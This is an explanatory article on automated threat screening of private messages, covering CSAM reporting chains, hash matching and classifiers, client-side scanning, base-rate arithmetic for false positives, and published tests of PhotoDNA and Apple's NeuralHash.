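# Automated Threat Screening of Private Communications: False Positives, Civil Liberties and Oversight

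## How private messages are screened, and who does it

Automated threat screening uses software to search private messages, stored files and chatbot conversations for signs of crime or danger. The software checks everything that passes a given point, including innocent material, and flags a small part of it for closer attention. Most public knowledge of the practice comes from the search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning pictures and videos of such abuse. US companies that find CSAM must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that forwards reports to police around the world. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its tip line received 21.3 million reports that year, all but about 170,000 of them from companies.

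Four kinds of organisation screen private messages. Messaging, email and storage providers look mainly for known child abuse images, and some also look for new ones and for grooming, an adult's approach to a child for sexual purposes. Chatbot companies look for users who try to generate abuse material or who describe plans to hurt someone. Schools buy software that checks pupils' accounts and school laptops for signs of self-harm, bullying or violence. Intelligence agencies search the traffic they intercept for terrorism, espionage and other threats to the state. These groups overlap. The companies that report to NCMEC include the chatbot makers Character Technologies and X.AI, as well as Lightspeed Systems, which sells monitoring software to schools.

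The interests at stake are victims' safety, the privacy of everyone whose messages the software scans, free expression, and the presumption of innocence for anyone it flags.

### From a flag to a police file

*United States of America v. Nico Aaron Lowers* (Judge Thacker, 2026) shows the usual chain in an American criminal case. On 20 September 2019 a user uploaded 156 files to a Google Drive account, and within days Google's software had matched all of them to the company's list of known abuse files. Google staff opened 31 of the files, found apparent CSAM in each, and sent all 156 to NCMEC with a note of which ones they had viewed. An NCMEC employee opened only the same 31, then forwarded the report to a sheriff's office in Virginia. It was the wrong office, and the report sat there for about half a year before reaching the police in Chesapeake in May 2020. A detective there, without a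 warrant, opened a photo that no one earlier in the chain had seen.

The photo was CSAM, and the user later confessed to downloading such material, so the accusation was not wrongful. But the case shows how far a file can be passed along on the basis of a match alone. A correct flag can also affect people other than the uploader. Police searched the home at the registered address, where a couple lived with children aged 8 and 13, and seized ten devices with nothing illegal on them. The uploader was an older son who had moved out.

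People make the first judgements before any scan takes place. NCMEC analysts review a picture at least three times before they add its fingerprint to the list they share with companies, and Google's reviewers label files for a separate in-house list. Thacker points out that the court record held no evidence of how reliable those reviewers are, or of how often Google's software matches two different files.

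Whether a person reviews a flagged message depends on the company and the type of flag. Google promises that a person reviews all newly identified CSAM before the company acts on it, but it makes no such promise about matches with known files. Jasper (2022), a Google vice president, wrote in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* that human reviewers play a critical role in confirming matches. But court records show that Google has a reviewer open some matched files and not others. No reviewer opened the matched image in a New York case decided by the Second Circuit (2024). In Britain, the communications regulator, Ofcom, proposes in its *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review*, which covers intimate images shared without consent, that providers decide what share of matches people check based partly on how much they trust the tool.

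In the United States, when a platform reports a match automatically, without an employee viewing the file, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) cannot open the file and the police may need a warrant. Platforms may report this way because they have too few reviewers or want to spare them from seeing the material. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* attributes the restriction to two federal appeals court rulings. In 2016, one court ruled that NCMEC is part of the government or acts on its behalf, so constitutional limits on searches apply to it. In 2021, another held that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file unless the platform viewed it first. Appeals courts disagree about parts of this, and Fidell, Hardwicke, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in a *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, have asked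 the Supreme Court to decide whether a user's acceptance of a provider's terms of service lets the police search without a warrant.

Google can act against the account long before any police officer reads the report. It may show a warning, restrict some services or disable the whole account. A user whose account is disabled can appeal, and Google will review the appeal up to two times.

A text message goes through the same stages, except for the first. Suppose an adult stranger asks a thirteen-year-old girl for a picture. The provider has no list of known messages to check this one against, so its software has to score the wording or the account's behaviour. Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, give the example of a new account that contacts many apparent children and is often rejected, which may equally be grooming or spam. A moderator at the company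 then usually reads the flagged exchange. If the moderator confirms it, the company reports it to NCMEC, as US law has required for the online enticement of children since 2024. NCMEC adds any other information it has and sends the report to the country concerned. In Britain it goes to the National Crime Agency, whose staff review every report and pass some to local police.

Human reviewers can make mistakes. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, told Kiorri in *What happens to your private messages under ‘Chat Control’?* that company reviewers often misclassify ordinary teenage sexting and do not always establish what the sender intended.

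### Matching known files and judging new ones

A hash is a short string of digits that software computes from a file to identify it. A company can keep a list of hashes of known illegal pictures without keeping the pictures, and can compare every upload with that list with little computation. A cryptographic hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so it finds exact copies with a negligible risk of error but misses resized ones.

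A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when an image is changed slightly. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) gives a simplified example. The software turns a picture grey, shrinks it and divides it into a five-by-five grid of squares. It averages the shade within each square, then writes a 1 or a 0 depending on whether the square is brighter or darker than the average of all 25, producing a string of 25 digits. PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used tool, also computes its hashes square by square.

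The software measures the distance between the new picture's hash and each hash on the list. It flags the picture if any of these distances is at or below a limit that the company chooses. A higher limit catches more altered copies, but also more unrelated pictures that share a pattern of light and dark. The method compares whole images without identifying what they depict. In Ofcom's example, two similar photos of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photos of the same hamburger should not.

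Engineers train a classifier on examples of the target and on innocent examples, and it then gives each new item a score. If the score passes a threshold, the system flags the item. Providers use classifiers to look for abuse pictures that nobody has catalogued, and a classifier is usually the best way to filter text. Some text screening is cruder and relies on word lists. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a list of about 5,000 words, including slang, that the EU police agency Europol used to find talk of drugs and guns. According to the paper, putting such a list on everyone's phone would flag hunters, gun collectors and writers.

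Every correct match depends on a person having looked at the same picture, or nearly the same one, and judged it illegal. An innocent user gets flagged only if the software confuses two pictures or somebody put the wrong picture on the list. Deciding what belongs on the list is a matter of law as well as care, because Google's list holds "apparent" CSAM, and Thacker reads that word in the reporting statute to include debatable images. A classifier, by contrast, flags items that nobody has previously judged. Its score rests on resemblance, and much of what separates an abuse picture from a family photo, or grooming from flirtation between classmates, is not in the pixels or the words. Jasper says that Google designs its systems not to flag a picture of a child in the bathtub, and that about 90% of the imagery Google reports matches known files. Kiorri reports that researchers regard text screening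 as the most error-prone layer, because grooming can closely resemble ordinary conversation.

### Encryption and scanning on the device

All of this assumes that the provider can read the message. *Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021) defines end-to-end encryption as a system in which only the sender and the intended recipients hold the keys, so the provider of an app such as WhatsApp or Signal cannot read the messages. Its server carries scrambled text that looks random, and a hash of that text matches nothing. *SoK* (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023), a survey of the research, concludes that no method that depends on content can be applied directly to encrypted messages. The provider still has user reports and metadata, such as who contacts whom and how often. EU rules in force until 2028 let providers scan private messages voluntarily but exclude encrypted apps, and negotiators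 are still arguing over a permanent law.

Client-side scanning moves the check to the user's phone or computer. The company sends the list of hashes, or a classifier, in an ordinary software update. The scanner examines each item before the device encrypts it. If something matches, the device alerts the company, which will probably run a second scan on its server and may have a person look before it reports anything. Apple published the first concrete design in August 2021, for photos being uploaded to iCloud, and later dropped it.

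Abelson and colleagues, fourteen security researchers, object that such a scanner is a general surveillance tool restrained only by policy. A government can order the company to add other material to the list, and the phone's owner cannot check what is on it. Moving the scanner to the phone also makes it easier to attack, because hackers, foreign agencies, corrupt insiders and controlling partners can all get at a phone more easily than at a company's servers. Once there, they can study the scanner or turn it against the owner, for instance by planting harmless-looking pictures that set it off.

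Levy and Robinson, then technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote their reply in their own names and not as government policy. They accept that anyone can easily make innocent pictures that trigger a match, but argue that planting such pictures would achieve nothing because a match must pass several independent checks before it reaches the police. They propose that child protection groups agree on one common list, with private audits and cryptographic proof that it holds only abuse images, to prevent the list from being secretly widened. They concede that offenders who trade pictures could disable the scanner, but argue that a child being groomed by a stranger is unlikely to do so.

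The first of these answers depends on how reliable the checks are. Platforms do sometimes report matches that nobody has viewed, and in the Lowers case a photo reached a detective's screen that way. The second answer suits a list of pictures, whose entries an auditor can go through one by one, but not a classifier, which has no such entries. For text, though, Levy and Robinson suggest something much milder, a language model on the phone that warns the child when a conversation takes a risky turn and urges the child to report it. Nothing leaves the phone unless the child agrees, which avoids most of the objection but leaves it to a frightened or infatuated teenager to make the report.

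### What counts as an error

Screening sorts items into four groups, here with a letter for the number in each.

| | Real target | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | a (correct flag) | b (false positive) |
| **Not flagged** | c (false negative) | d (correctly left alone) |

A false positive is an innocent item or person that the system flags, and a false negative is a real target that it misses. Three measures follow:

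- The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that get flagged, b / (b + d).
- Recall is the share of real targets that the system flags, a / (a + c).
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct, a / (a + b).

Raising the threshold shrinks b and swells c, so a company can usually buy fewer false alarms with more misses.

"Error rate" has no fixed meaning. A vendor that reports an error rate of 1% may mean that its tool flags 1% of innocent messages, or that 1% of its flags are wrong. These measures differ greatly when the target is rare. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) shows how loosely companies use the term even when a law requires them to report it. Google reported an error rate of 1.14% for 2023 because its reviewers did not confirm 18 of the 1,576 files that its software had flagged. This figure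 is b / (a + b), or one minus precision, treating the reviewers' judgments as correct. It is not a false positive rate, because it leaves out the innocent files that the software did not flag.

Yubo, a social app, based its figure of 20% on the flagged grooming cases in which its moderators took no action. Meta divided the items it restored after appeals by all the items it had acted on, which leaves out every mistake that users did not contest. LinkedIn reported 0% because it had no appeals and therefore no reversals. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a figure. Breyer says that more than half of the reports reaching Germany are not criminally relevant, but he is applying German criminal law to reports that company reviewers have already assessed. None of these figures measures recall, because nobody has counted the abuse that the software missed.

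## Why screening for something rare produces many false alarms

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all screened messages that are real threats. When the base rate is very low, a tool that flags only a very small share of innocent messages can still be wrong about nearly every message it flags.

Suppose a provider scans N messages. Let b now stand for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. The stream contains N·b targets, and the tool flags a share r of them, which makes N·r·b correct flags. The other N·(1 − b) messages are innocent, and the tool flags a share f of those, which makes N·f·(1 − b) false ones. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, and N cancels out:

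precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

This is a case of Bayes' theorem, the rule for getting from the probability that a target is flagged to the probability that something flagged is a target.

Suppose a hypothetical tool screens a billion messages, of which one in a million is a target. The tool has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 targets and about a million of the 999,999,000 innocent messages. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore about 0.09%, or roughly 1,100 false flags for every correct one.

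Before the scan, the odds that a given message was a target were about one to a million. A flag multiplies those odds by r/f, which here is 900, raising them to about one to 1,100. A flagged message is still almost certainly innocent because it was so unlikely to be a target in the first place.

For half of the flags to be correct, the false ones would have to fall from a million to 900. That requires a false positive rate of about 9 in 10 million, about 1,100 times lower than in the example. Better recall would hardly help, since a tool that caught all 1,000 targets at the example's false positive rate would have a precision of 0.1%.

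### Adding a reviewer

Suppose a person then checks every flag, and reviewers uphold 95% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones. They pass on 855 real targets and about 20,000 innocent messages, which raises precision to only about 4%, and they wrongly dismiss 45 real targets. At a minute per flag, the review takes almost 17,000 hours, roughly a year's work for ten people.

A second, equally accurate reviewer would cut the innocent messages to about 400 and keep 812 of the targets, for a precision of 67%. This works only if the two reviewers judge independently. If both see the same ambiguous photo and lack the same context, they will often make the same mistake, and the second check will add little.

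### From messages to people

Even a very low error rate per message adds up over a year. Suppose the tool wrongly flags only one innocent message in a million, a thousandth of the rate above. Nearly half of its flags would then be correct, even without a reviewer. Someone who sends 50 innocent messages a day sends 18,250 a year, and the chance that the tool flags at least one of them is 1 − 0.999999^18,250, or about 1.8%. Over ten years, the chance is about 17%. Twenty million such users would send a billion messages a day, and each year the tool would wrongly flag about 360,000 people at least once.

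This calculation gives every message the same independent chance of a false flag, but the chance depends on what a person sends. Parents of toddlers, doctors who receive photos of rashes and teenagers who flirt by text all produce more borderline material than most people. Suppose that the year's 365,000 false flags all fall on 1% of the twenty million users. Each of those 200,000 people then has an 84% chance of at least one false flag, and everyone else gets none. The tool flags fewer people in total, about 168,000, but it flags many of them repeatedly, and a reviewer could easily mistake the repetition for confirmation.

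Any safeguard that counts flags per account depends on errors falling at random across accounts. Apple's design for scanning iCloud photos, as Abelson and colleagues describe it, would have alerted the company only after at least thirty matches on one device. If errors occurred at random in one photo in a million, thirty false matches on one phone would practically never happen. But if the software wrongly matched one in a thousand of a particular family's photos, a family taking 50 photos a day would reach thirty false matches in under two years.

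Errors also cluster when somebody causes them. Wilde (2026) reports in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* that prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024 because hijackers had used other people's social media accounts to post abuse material. In such a case the software can identify the file correctly but implicate the wrong person, and a false positive rate measured on files would not count that error.

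### From hackers to terrorists

Axelsson (2000) brought the argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which examines software that watches a computer system for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the target is. Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose machines log a million records a day. If there are two break-ins a day and each leaves traces in ten records, the base rate is 2 in 100,000, which is twenty times higher than in the message example. Even if a detector caught every break-in, it would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

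Axelsson then compared published test results with that standard. Detectors that look for unusual behaviour fell short of it, mostly by orders of magnitude. Some detectors that look for the signatures of known attacks came close, though he left open whether they would do as well outside the tests. The difference between the two types resembles that between classifiers and hash matching.

He also asked how many false alarms a person will tolerate. He found no experiments on security staff, but research on operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most would lose all faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. The reviewers in the example above see only one real target in about 1,100 flags, so it is generous to assume that they still recognise 95% of the real ones.

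Axelsson conceded that his base rate was an assumption and that his result depended on the unit of analysis, which he had set at ten log records. The choice of unit also affects results in message screening. A man who grooms a child may send hundreds of messages, each harmless when read alone. A tool that scores whole conversations has more evidence about each one and fewer innocent units to misclassify than a tool that scores single messages, so the two tools' figures are not comparable.

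Cybersecurity researchers were slow to account for base rates. Erbacher (2022), of the US Army Research Laboratory, wrote in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still had no clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate is. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) described a classifier for malicious computer commands that produced far more false positives than its developers had expected, which they later traced to the low base rate of malicious commands.

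After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies became interested in data mining, which means searching large databases for patterns that predict what people will do. Schneier's *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* (2005), published in *Wired*, argued that it would reduce privacy without improving security. Jonas, a data scientist at IBM, and Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, made the case in more detail in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006). They borrowed an example from the law professor Jeffrey Rosen, in which a system with 99% accuracy looks for the 19 hijackers among almost 300 million Americans and wrongly flags about 3 million people.

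They also argue that a tool's accuracy depends on the known cases used to build it. Companies that look for credit card fraud build their models on many thousands of known cases a year. Major terrorist attacks come once every few years, and each differs from the last, so they provide little data for building a model. On this view, rarity both lowers the precision of any given tool and makes a good tool harder to build. This applies much more to planned violence than to child abuse images, of which investigators have millions.

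Jonas and Harper also describe how Hank Asher, the owner of a data company, searched his records after the attacks for people with characteristics he associated with terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. His list had 1,200 names, five of them hijackers. More than 99% of the list was wrong, as Jonas and Harper stress, but five in 1,200 is more than 60,000 times the share of hijackers in the population, and police can look into 1,200 people. Their stronger objection is that Asher drew up the list after the attacks, when the hijackers' identities and methods were known, so his success is little evidence that he could have found them beforehand.

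The fullest official treatment is the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), by a committee of engineers, statisticians, lawyers and police that advised the US government. The committee considered a system that scores everyone on how much they deserve investigation, and concluded that any realistic threshold would produce "enormous numbers of false positives". One remedy is to score small groups instead of individuals, because terrorists with big plans tend to work in cells. Analysts could then drop high-scoring people who belong to no suspicious group, but they might miss someone who acts alone.

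The committee explained that the same methods succeed against fraud because a bank soon learns which of its alarms were right and can correct its model. The bank can also clear up a false alarm by contacting the customer. Counterterrorism analysts rarely learn whether they were right about the people they flag. The National Research Council judged the automated identification of terrorists neither feasible nor desirable, because false leads would exhaust any reasonable number of investigators. It did see a use for searches that help analysts find patterns already linked to earlier plots, provided that nobody is arrested, searched or denied a right based on the result alone.

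### When the argument weakens

Screening for something rare can still be useful if the false positive rate is even lower than the base rate. If the tool in the example wrongly flagged one message in a billion, it would produce one false flag alongside its 900 correct ones. Exact matching by cryptographic hash does at least that well, apart from mistakes in the list itself. Perceptual hashing may too, but according to Wilde, the industry's usual figure of one error in a trillion is not supported by any published method. There is much less reason to expect such low rates from classifiers for new images or text, which have to distinguish between things that look alike.

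Choosing whom to scan changes the base rate. Suppose police obtain an order for the messages of specific suspects, and one message in a hundred is a target. The same tool, with its recall and false positive rate of 0.1% unchanged, now has a precision of 90%. A much less accurate tool would also be good enough. Wilde cites research classifiers in North Rhine-Westphalia that wrongly flag five to seven per cent of innocent files. That error rate is tolerable when sorting seized devices, but it would produce at least 50 million false flags in the billion messages. Jonas and Harper allow for the same exception when investigators narrow the search to data already known to be rich in real cases. Targeted scanning cannot, however, find an offender whom nobody suspects, and finding such people is the main reason for scanning everyone.

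Successive checks help to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Each independent check multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by its own r/f, so the reviewer in the example multiplies them by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. Apple planned to follow its count of thirty matches with a second, secret perceptual hash on its own servers and then a human reviewer. The second hash would have stopped many pictures that an attacker had built to fool the first. It would have done less against an innocent picture that resembles one on the list, because both hashes depend on how an image looks. A reviewer who opens the picture has different information, so human review helps more after hash matching than after a text classifier, where the reviewer may have no more information than the software had.

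Low precision also matters less when a false flag does little harm. Jonas and Harper note that over 90% of the people marketers select for junk mail do not respond, but each mistake wastes only a dollar's postage and a moment of the recipient's time. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, points out in its *Briefing on the fundamental differences between spam/malware filters and CSA detection* (2025) that a spam filter reports only to the user, who can retrieve a wrongly flagged message. It contrasts this with the European Commission's proposed scanning law, under which a new EU agency would forward every report to the police unless it was manifestly unfounded. The warning that Levy and Robinson suggest, shown only to the child on their own phone, is closer to a spam filter. It could be wrong quite often and still be useful, as long as children did not learn to ignore it.

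### The dispute over "millions of errors"

In July 2023 more than 300 security researchers and academics signed an open letter against the EU proposal (announced in EDRi's *Open letter*, 2023). They wrote that scanning the messages Europeans send through a single app would mean "millions of errors every day". A week later the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs Canada's tip line and a crawler that searches the web for known abuse images, replied in *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies*. Its director of IT asked what the estimate was based on and complained that the signatories never said how many errors would be acceptable. He added that critics had made the same prediction about PhotoDNA and that "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized".

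Whether the number is right depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. An app that carries ten billion messages a day would produce a million errors a day at a rate of one in 10,000, and ten a day at one in a billion. The Canadian charity is right to ask how the number was calculated. Popular versions of the argument often assume a rate. Alvy (2026), in *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros*, assumes an error rate of 1% and correctly calculates that 100 million harmless items would produce a million false alarms, but gives no reason for choosing 1%.

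The charity's evidence, however, is narrower in scope than the letter. PhotoDNA matches known images, and the formula predicts few false alarms for this if the matching is strict. The letter concerned a law that would also make providers look for grooming, which means judging text. The charity's crawler searches the web for abuse images and does not read private messages, so it probably works with a much higher base rate. A false match that a company's reviewer dismisses also leaves no public trace. The lack of a visible flood of false alarms is still evidence against very high error rates for PhotoDNA, because one false match in a thousand would have swamped the companies that use it. But it can't be used to distinguish a rate of one in a hundred million from one in a trillion, or to estimate the error rates of classifiers.

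The researchers still hold this view. In a September 2025 letter quoted by TechRadar, they called the error rates of the best detectors "unacceptably high" for scanning hundreds of millions of users. The latest letter had 594 signatures on 1 December 2026, according to the Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). Alvy put the total above 650 a day later and calls the letter the fifth such warning since 2023.

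Companies could settle the false positive rate of each scanning tool by publishing how many items it scanned and how many it falsely flagged, counting flags before reviewers remove any. Dividing false flags by items scanned gives a figure very close to the rate, because nearly everything a provider scans is innocent. The 18 flagged files that Google's reviewers did not confirm are only the numerator. The rate would be one in a million if the software had checked 18 million files, and one in a billion if it had checked 18 billion. Wilde proposes a similar legal requirement for known material, with performance measured on unfiltered traffic and published at regular intervals.

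Recall is much harder to measure. In the example, the tool misses 100 targets in a billion messages, so a reviewer would have to read about ten million unflagged private messages to expect to find one miss. Providers can plant known files in the stream and count how many the software catches, but that tests only known files. Wilde doubts that anyone can establish an error rate beforehand for uncatalogued material, and would allow scanning for it only after the provider had registered a validation plan.

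### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold for flagging messages depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false flag, as well as on the error rates. Let M be the harm of missing a target and F the harm of flagging an innocent message. If p is the probability that an item is a target, the expected harm is p·M if the provider leaves it alone and (1 − p)·F if the provider flags it. Flagging is better when p is greater than F / (F + M). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false flag, the provider should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being a target.

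The table applies this to the billion messages at three possible settings of one tool. All three rows are invented, and the middle one is the example used so far. The table measures harm in units of one false flag, for three views of how bad a miss is.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Missed targets | False flags | Cost if a miss counts as 100 | Cost if a miss counts as 10,000 | Cost if a miss counts as 1 million |
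|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 10 million | 1 billion |
| High | 50% | 0.001% | 500 | 10,000 | **60,000** | 5 million | 500 million |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 100 | 1 million | 1 million | **2 million** | 101 million |
| Low | 99% | 1% | 10 | 10 million | 10 million | 10.1 million | **20 million** |

Someone who considers one missed target as bad as 100 false flags should choose the high threshold, and even switching the tool off would be better than using the middle one. Someone who considers a miss as bad as a million false flags should choose the low threshold and accept ten million of them. The average number of false flags per target caught can mislead because it hides how many are added each time the threshold is lowered. The middle threshold averages about 1,100, but moving to it from the high threshold catches 400 more targets and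 adds 990,000 false flags, or almost 2,500 for each additional target. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 100,000 for each additional target.

The National Research Council calls it a fallacy to say that it is better to be safe than sorry, because officials who say so picture one miss traded against one false alarm, when the real trade is one miss against an enormous number of false alarms. That is a good reason to compare the total harms, but it does not show which is greater. A very large number of brief and harmless checks might be worth it to prevent an attack that would kill thousands. The committee adds that the checks are often not harmless, and that every false lead takes investigators away from real ones. Large numbers of false flags can therefore cause additional misses, which the table leaves out.

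People disagree about how bad a false positive is and how bad a miss is. The team that built the classifier for malicious commands preferred extra false positives to extra misses, as long as analysts could review them, but those false positives were lines of computer code. When the false positive is a person, F could range from a stranger's glance at a family photo to a police search. The public may be more tolerant of false positives than civil liberties groups expect. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) reports an experiment on traveller screening in which the acceptability of false positives was "surprisingly high". The paper nonetheless treats them as a threat to privacy, non-discrimination and the right to a judicial remedy, which a person keeps even if most others would accept the intrusion.

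Since F depends on what happens next, a single threshold for every response makes little sense. The National Research Council argues, for example, that keeping an airline passenger off a plane calls for a higher score than looking at a few more of their records. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is too expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and it proposes "waiting-time policies" that govern the response to the detector's signals. A messaging provider could likewise warn a user at a low score, send the message to a reviewer at a higher one, and disable the account or report to the police only once the evidence is much stronger. In the running example, a referral straight from the software makes sense only if a miss is more than about 1,100 times as bad as a false referral. After one round of review, that ratio falls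 to about 23.

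## Laboratory tests of the detection tools

The error rates in these examples were invented. Measured rates vary widely, even between tests of the same software. Scheffler and Mayer report that published false positive rates for perceptual hashes alone range from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 100 million. Classifiers typically have higher rates. Much of the variation comes from which pictures the testers chose and what they counted as a single trial.

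### PhotoDNA

Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, tested the tool on 2,000 photos of cheerleaders in similar poses, a hard set because different photos look alike. He compressed, resized and cropped the photos and measured how far each copy's hash moved from the original's. He also compared the originals with one another to look for false matches. The results depend on the distance limit, since a higher limit allows looser matches.

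| Distance limit | Compressed copies found | Copies found after losing 9 rows and columns of pixels | Copies found after losing 19 | Photos with a false match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.4% | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
| 150 | 98.7% | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 175 | 99.6% | 56.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 225 | 99.9% | 96.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 100% | 99.9% | 38.4% | 0.6% |

PhotoDNA recognises nearly all compressed copies at a strict matching threshold, but it is weak against cropping. Trimming 19 rows and columns from photos 400 pixels long made it miss practically every copy at any threshold that produced no false matches.

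Steinebach also searched for false matches in 160,000 everyday photos. The closest pair was a colour and a black-and-white version of the same photo, and the next closest, at a distance of 221, seemed to come from the same series. He considers a distance limit between 150 and 175 a good compromise, but warns that a live system might need a stricter one because it would check billions of pictures a day against a longer list. Microsoft has not disclosed the limit it uses.

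Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, got worse results using leaked PhotoDNA code. They compared 202,599 celebrity portraits with one another and found one false match at a limit of 150 and 32 at a limit of 175. At those limits, the software also missed 24% and 18% of the 4,629 images they judged to be near-duplicates. It missed about 1% of Steinebach's compressed copies, but he had made each of them from a single photo. The near-duplicates among the portraits include separate shots in almost the same pose, which a tool for finding copies arguably need not match. An equally large set of pictures without people produced no false matches.

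Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that among 100 million portraits, 0.5% would have a false match at the stricter limit and 16% at the looser one. These percentages give the chance that a portrait matches any of the others in the set, whereas a provider compares each picture only with a list of known abuse images. The provider's rate of false matches therefore depends on the length of that list.

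One false match among nearly 20 billion pairs of portraits is a rate of about 1 in 20 billion comparisons. NCMEC alone has shared over nine million hashes, according to Wilde, and at that rate an innocent portrait compared with nine million others would have about a 1 in 2,200 chance of a false match. The chance in live traffic is probably far lower, because neither users' photos nor the list consist entirely of portraits, and flags on 1 in 2,200 photos would have overwhelmed every large provider. An estimate based on a single match is also very uncertain.

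### Where "one in a trillion" comes from

Two figures for PhotoDNA circulate, and neither is backed by a published test. The first is one in 50 billion. In *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, his testimony to the US Congress, Farid (2019) called this the "expected error rate" of the technique, which he had helped to develop, but did not explain how he arrived at it. The European Commission repeated the number in 2023, describing it as "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced it back to Farid and noted that it also appears in a list of requirements that Farid, Microsoft and NCMEC drew up in 2008, before PhotoDNA existed. The number may have been a target that people later mistook for a result.

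In SafeToNet Foundation's podcast *Digital Crime Scenes* (2021), the interviewer listed those requirements and suggested that they had been set up to fail. Farid agreed and added that meeting any one of them would have been impossible with the technology of the time "and even today". He was apparently talking about an earlier and harder problem that the industry had tried to solve before it turned to matching known images, so his remark is not an admission about PhotoDNA.

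Steinebach attributes the second figure, one in a trillion, to a study by NCMEC, which also claimed that the tool misses fewer than 2% of known images. He suspects that the false positive figure mixes measurement with mathematical assumptions, and he finds both rates unrealistic for cropped pictures.

If a tool makes no errors in n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a false-match rate of one in a trillion per picture would therefore take about three trillion innocent pictures without a false match. A rate of one in a trillion per comparison would be much easier to confirm, because checking a million pictures against three million hashes makes three trillion comparisons. But at that rate, the risk of a false match for a picture checked against all three million hashes could be as high as three in a million.

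The figure of one in 50 billion is ambiguous in the same way. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel treat it as a rate per picture, which matches the wording of the 2008 requirements, and conclude that PhotoDNA falls short of it by many orders of magnitude. As a rate per comparison, it would be quite close to their result at the stricter limit.

### Apple's NeuralHash

Apple (2021) reported testing NeuralHash, the perceptual hash in its plan for iCloud photos, against hashes of NCMEC's actual collection. Of 100 million photographs that were not CSAM, three matched. In a separate run, none of about 500,000 pornographic images of adults matched. The second result is less reassuring than it sounds, because by the 3/n rule, zero matches in a sample of that size is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to six in a million, 200 times the rate observed for the photographs.

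Apple then allowed for a worse error rate of one in a million and required thirty matches so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. Unlike PhotoDNA's trillion figure, which is for pictures, this one is for accounts, and it depends on the assumption, questioned earlier, that errors fall at random.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone and ran it on the celebrity portraits. They found 24 portraits that shared a hash with a different-looking portrait, and the number rose to 588 when they heavily blurred the pictures. NeuralHash also missed 65% of the near-duplicates, but the test counted only identical hashes as matches, and Apple's documents indicate that close ones count too. Apple reproduced all the results.

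The cause seems to be that portraits resemble each other. A NeuralHash has 96 binary digits, and in a good hash each should be a 1 about half the time, independently of the rest. This was roughly true for pictures without people. For portraits, 30 of the digits were 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time, and many digits tended to change together. The hashes of portraits therefore fall in a small part of the possible range, which makes accidental matches more likely.

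These results are hard to reconcile with Apple's unless the pictures explain the difference. At the portraits' collision rate, checking 100 million pictures against a list of just one million hashes would have produced more than 50,000 false matches, whereas Apple found three. Its document does not describe the 100 million photographs, but they were presumably far more varied than a set of celebrity headshots. A tool's false positive rate depends on the pictures it checks, so a user who mostly stores close-ups of faces may have a higher rate than average.

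Researchers have also shown that people can produce false matches on purpose.

Apple paused the plan, then abandoned it in December 2022. In a letter to the Heat Initiative, a group that wanted the plan revived, Apple (2023) said that it could not scan everyone's stored photos without endangering its users' security and privacy. It argued that scanning would give data thieves new openings, and that a system built for one kind of content would invite demands to search for others, such as political activity. The only errors the letter mentions are those of other companies' systems, which had flagged innocent parents for sharing ordinary pictures of their babies. The letter does not suggest that NeuralHash had failed Apple's own accuracy tests.

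### Classifiers for new images

In his 2019 testimony, Farid ridiculed the idea that AI would soon replace hash matching. He cited a Facebook classifier that could tell broccoli from marijuana with only 91% accuracy. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but published results for similar tasks are still far worse than those for hash matching.

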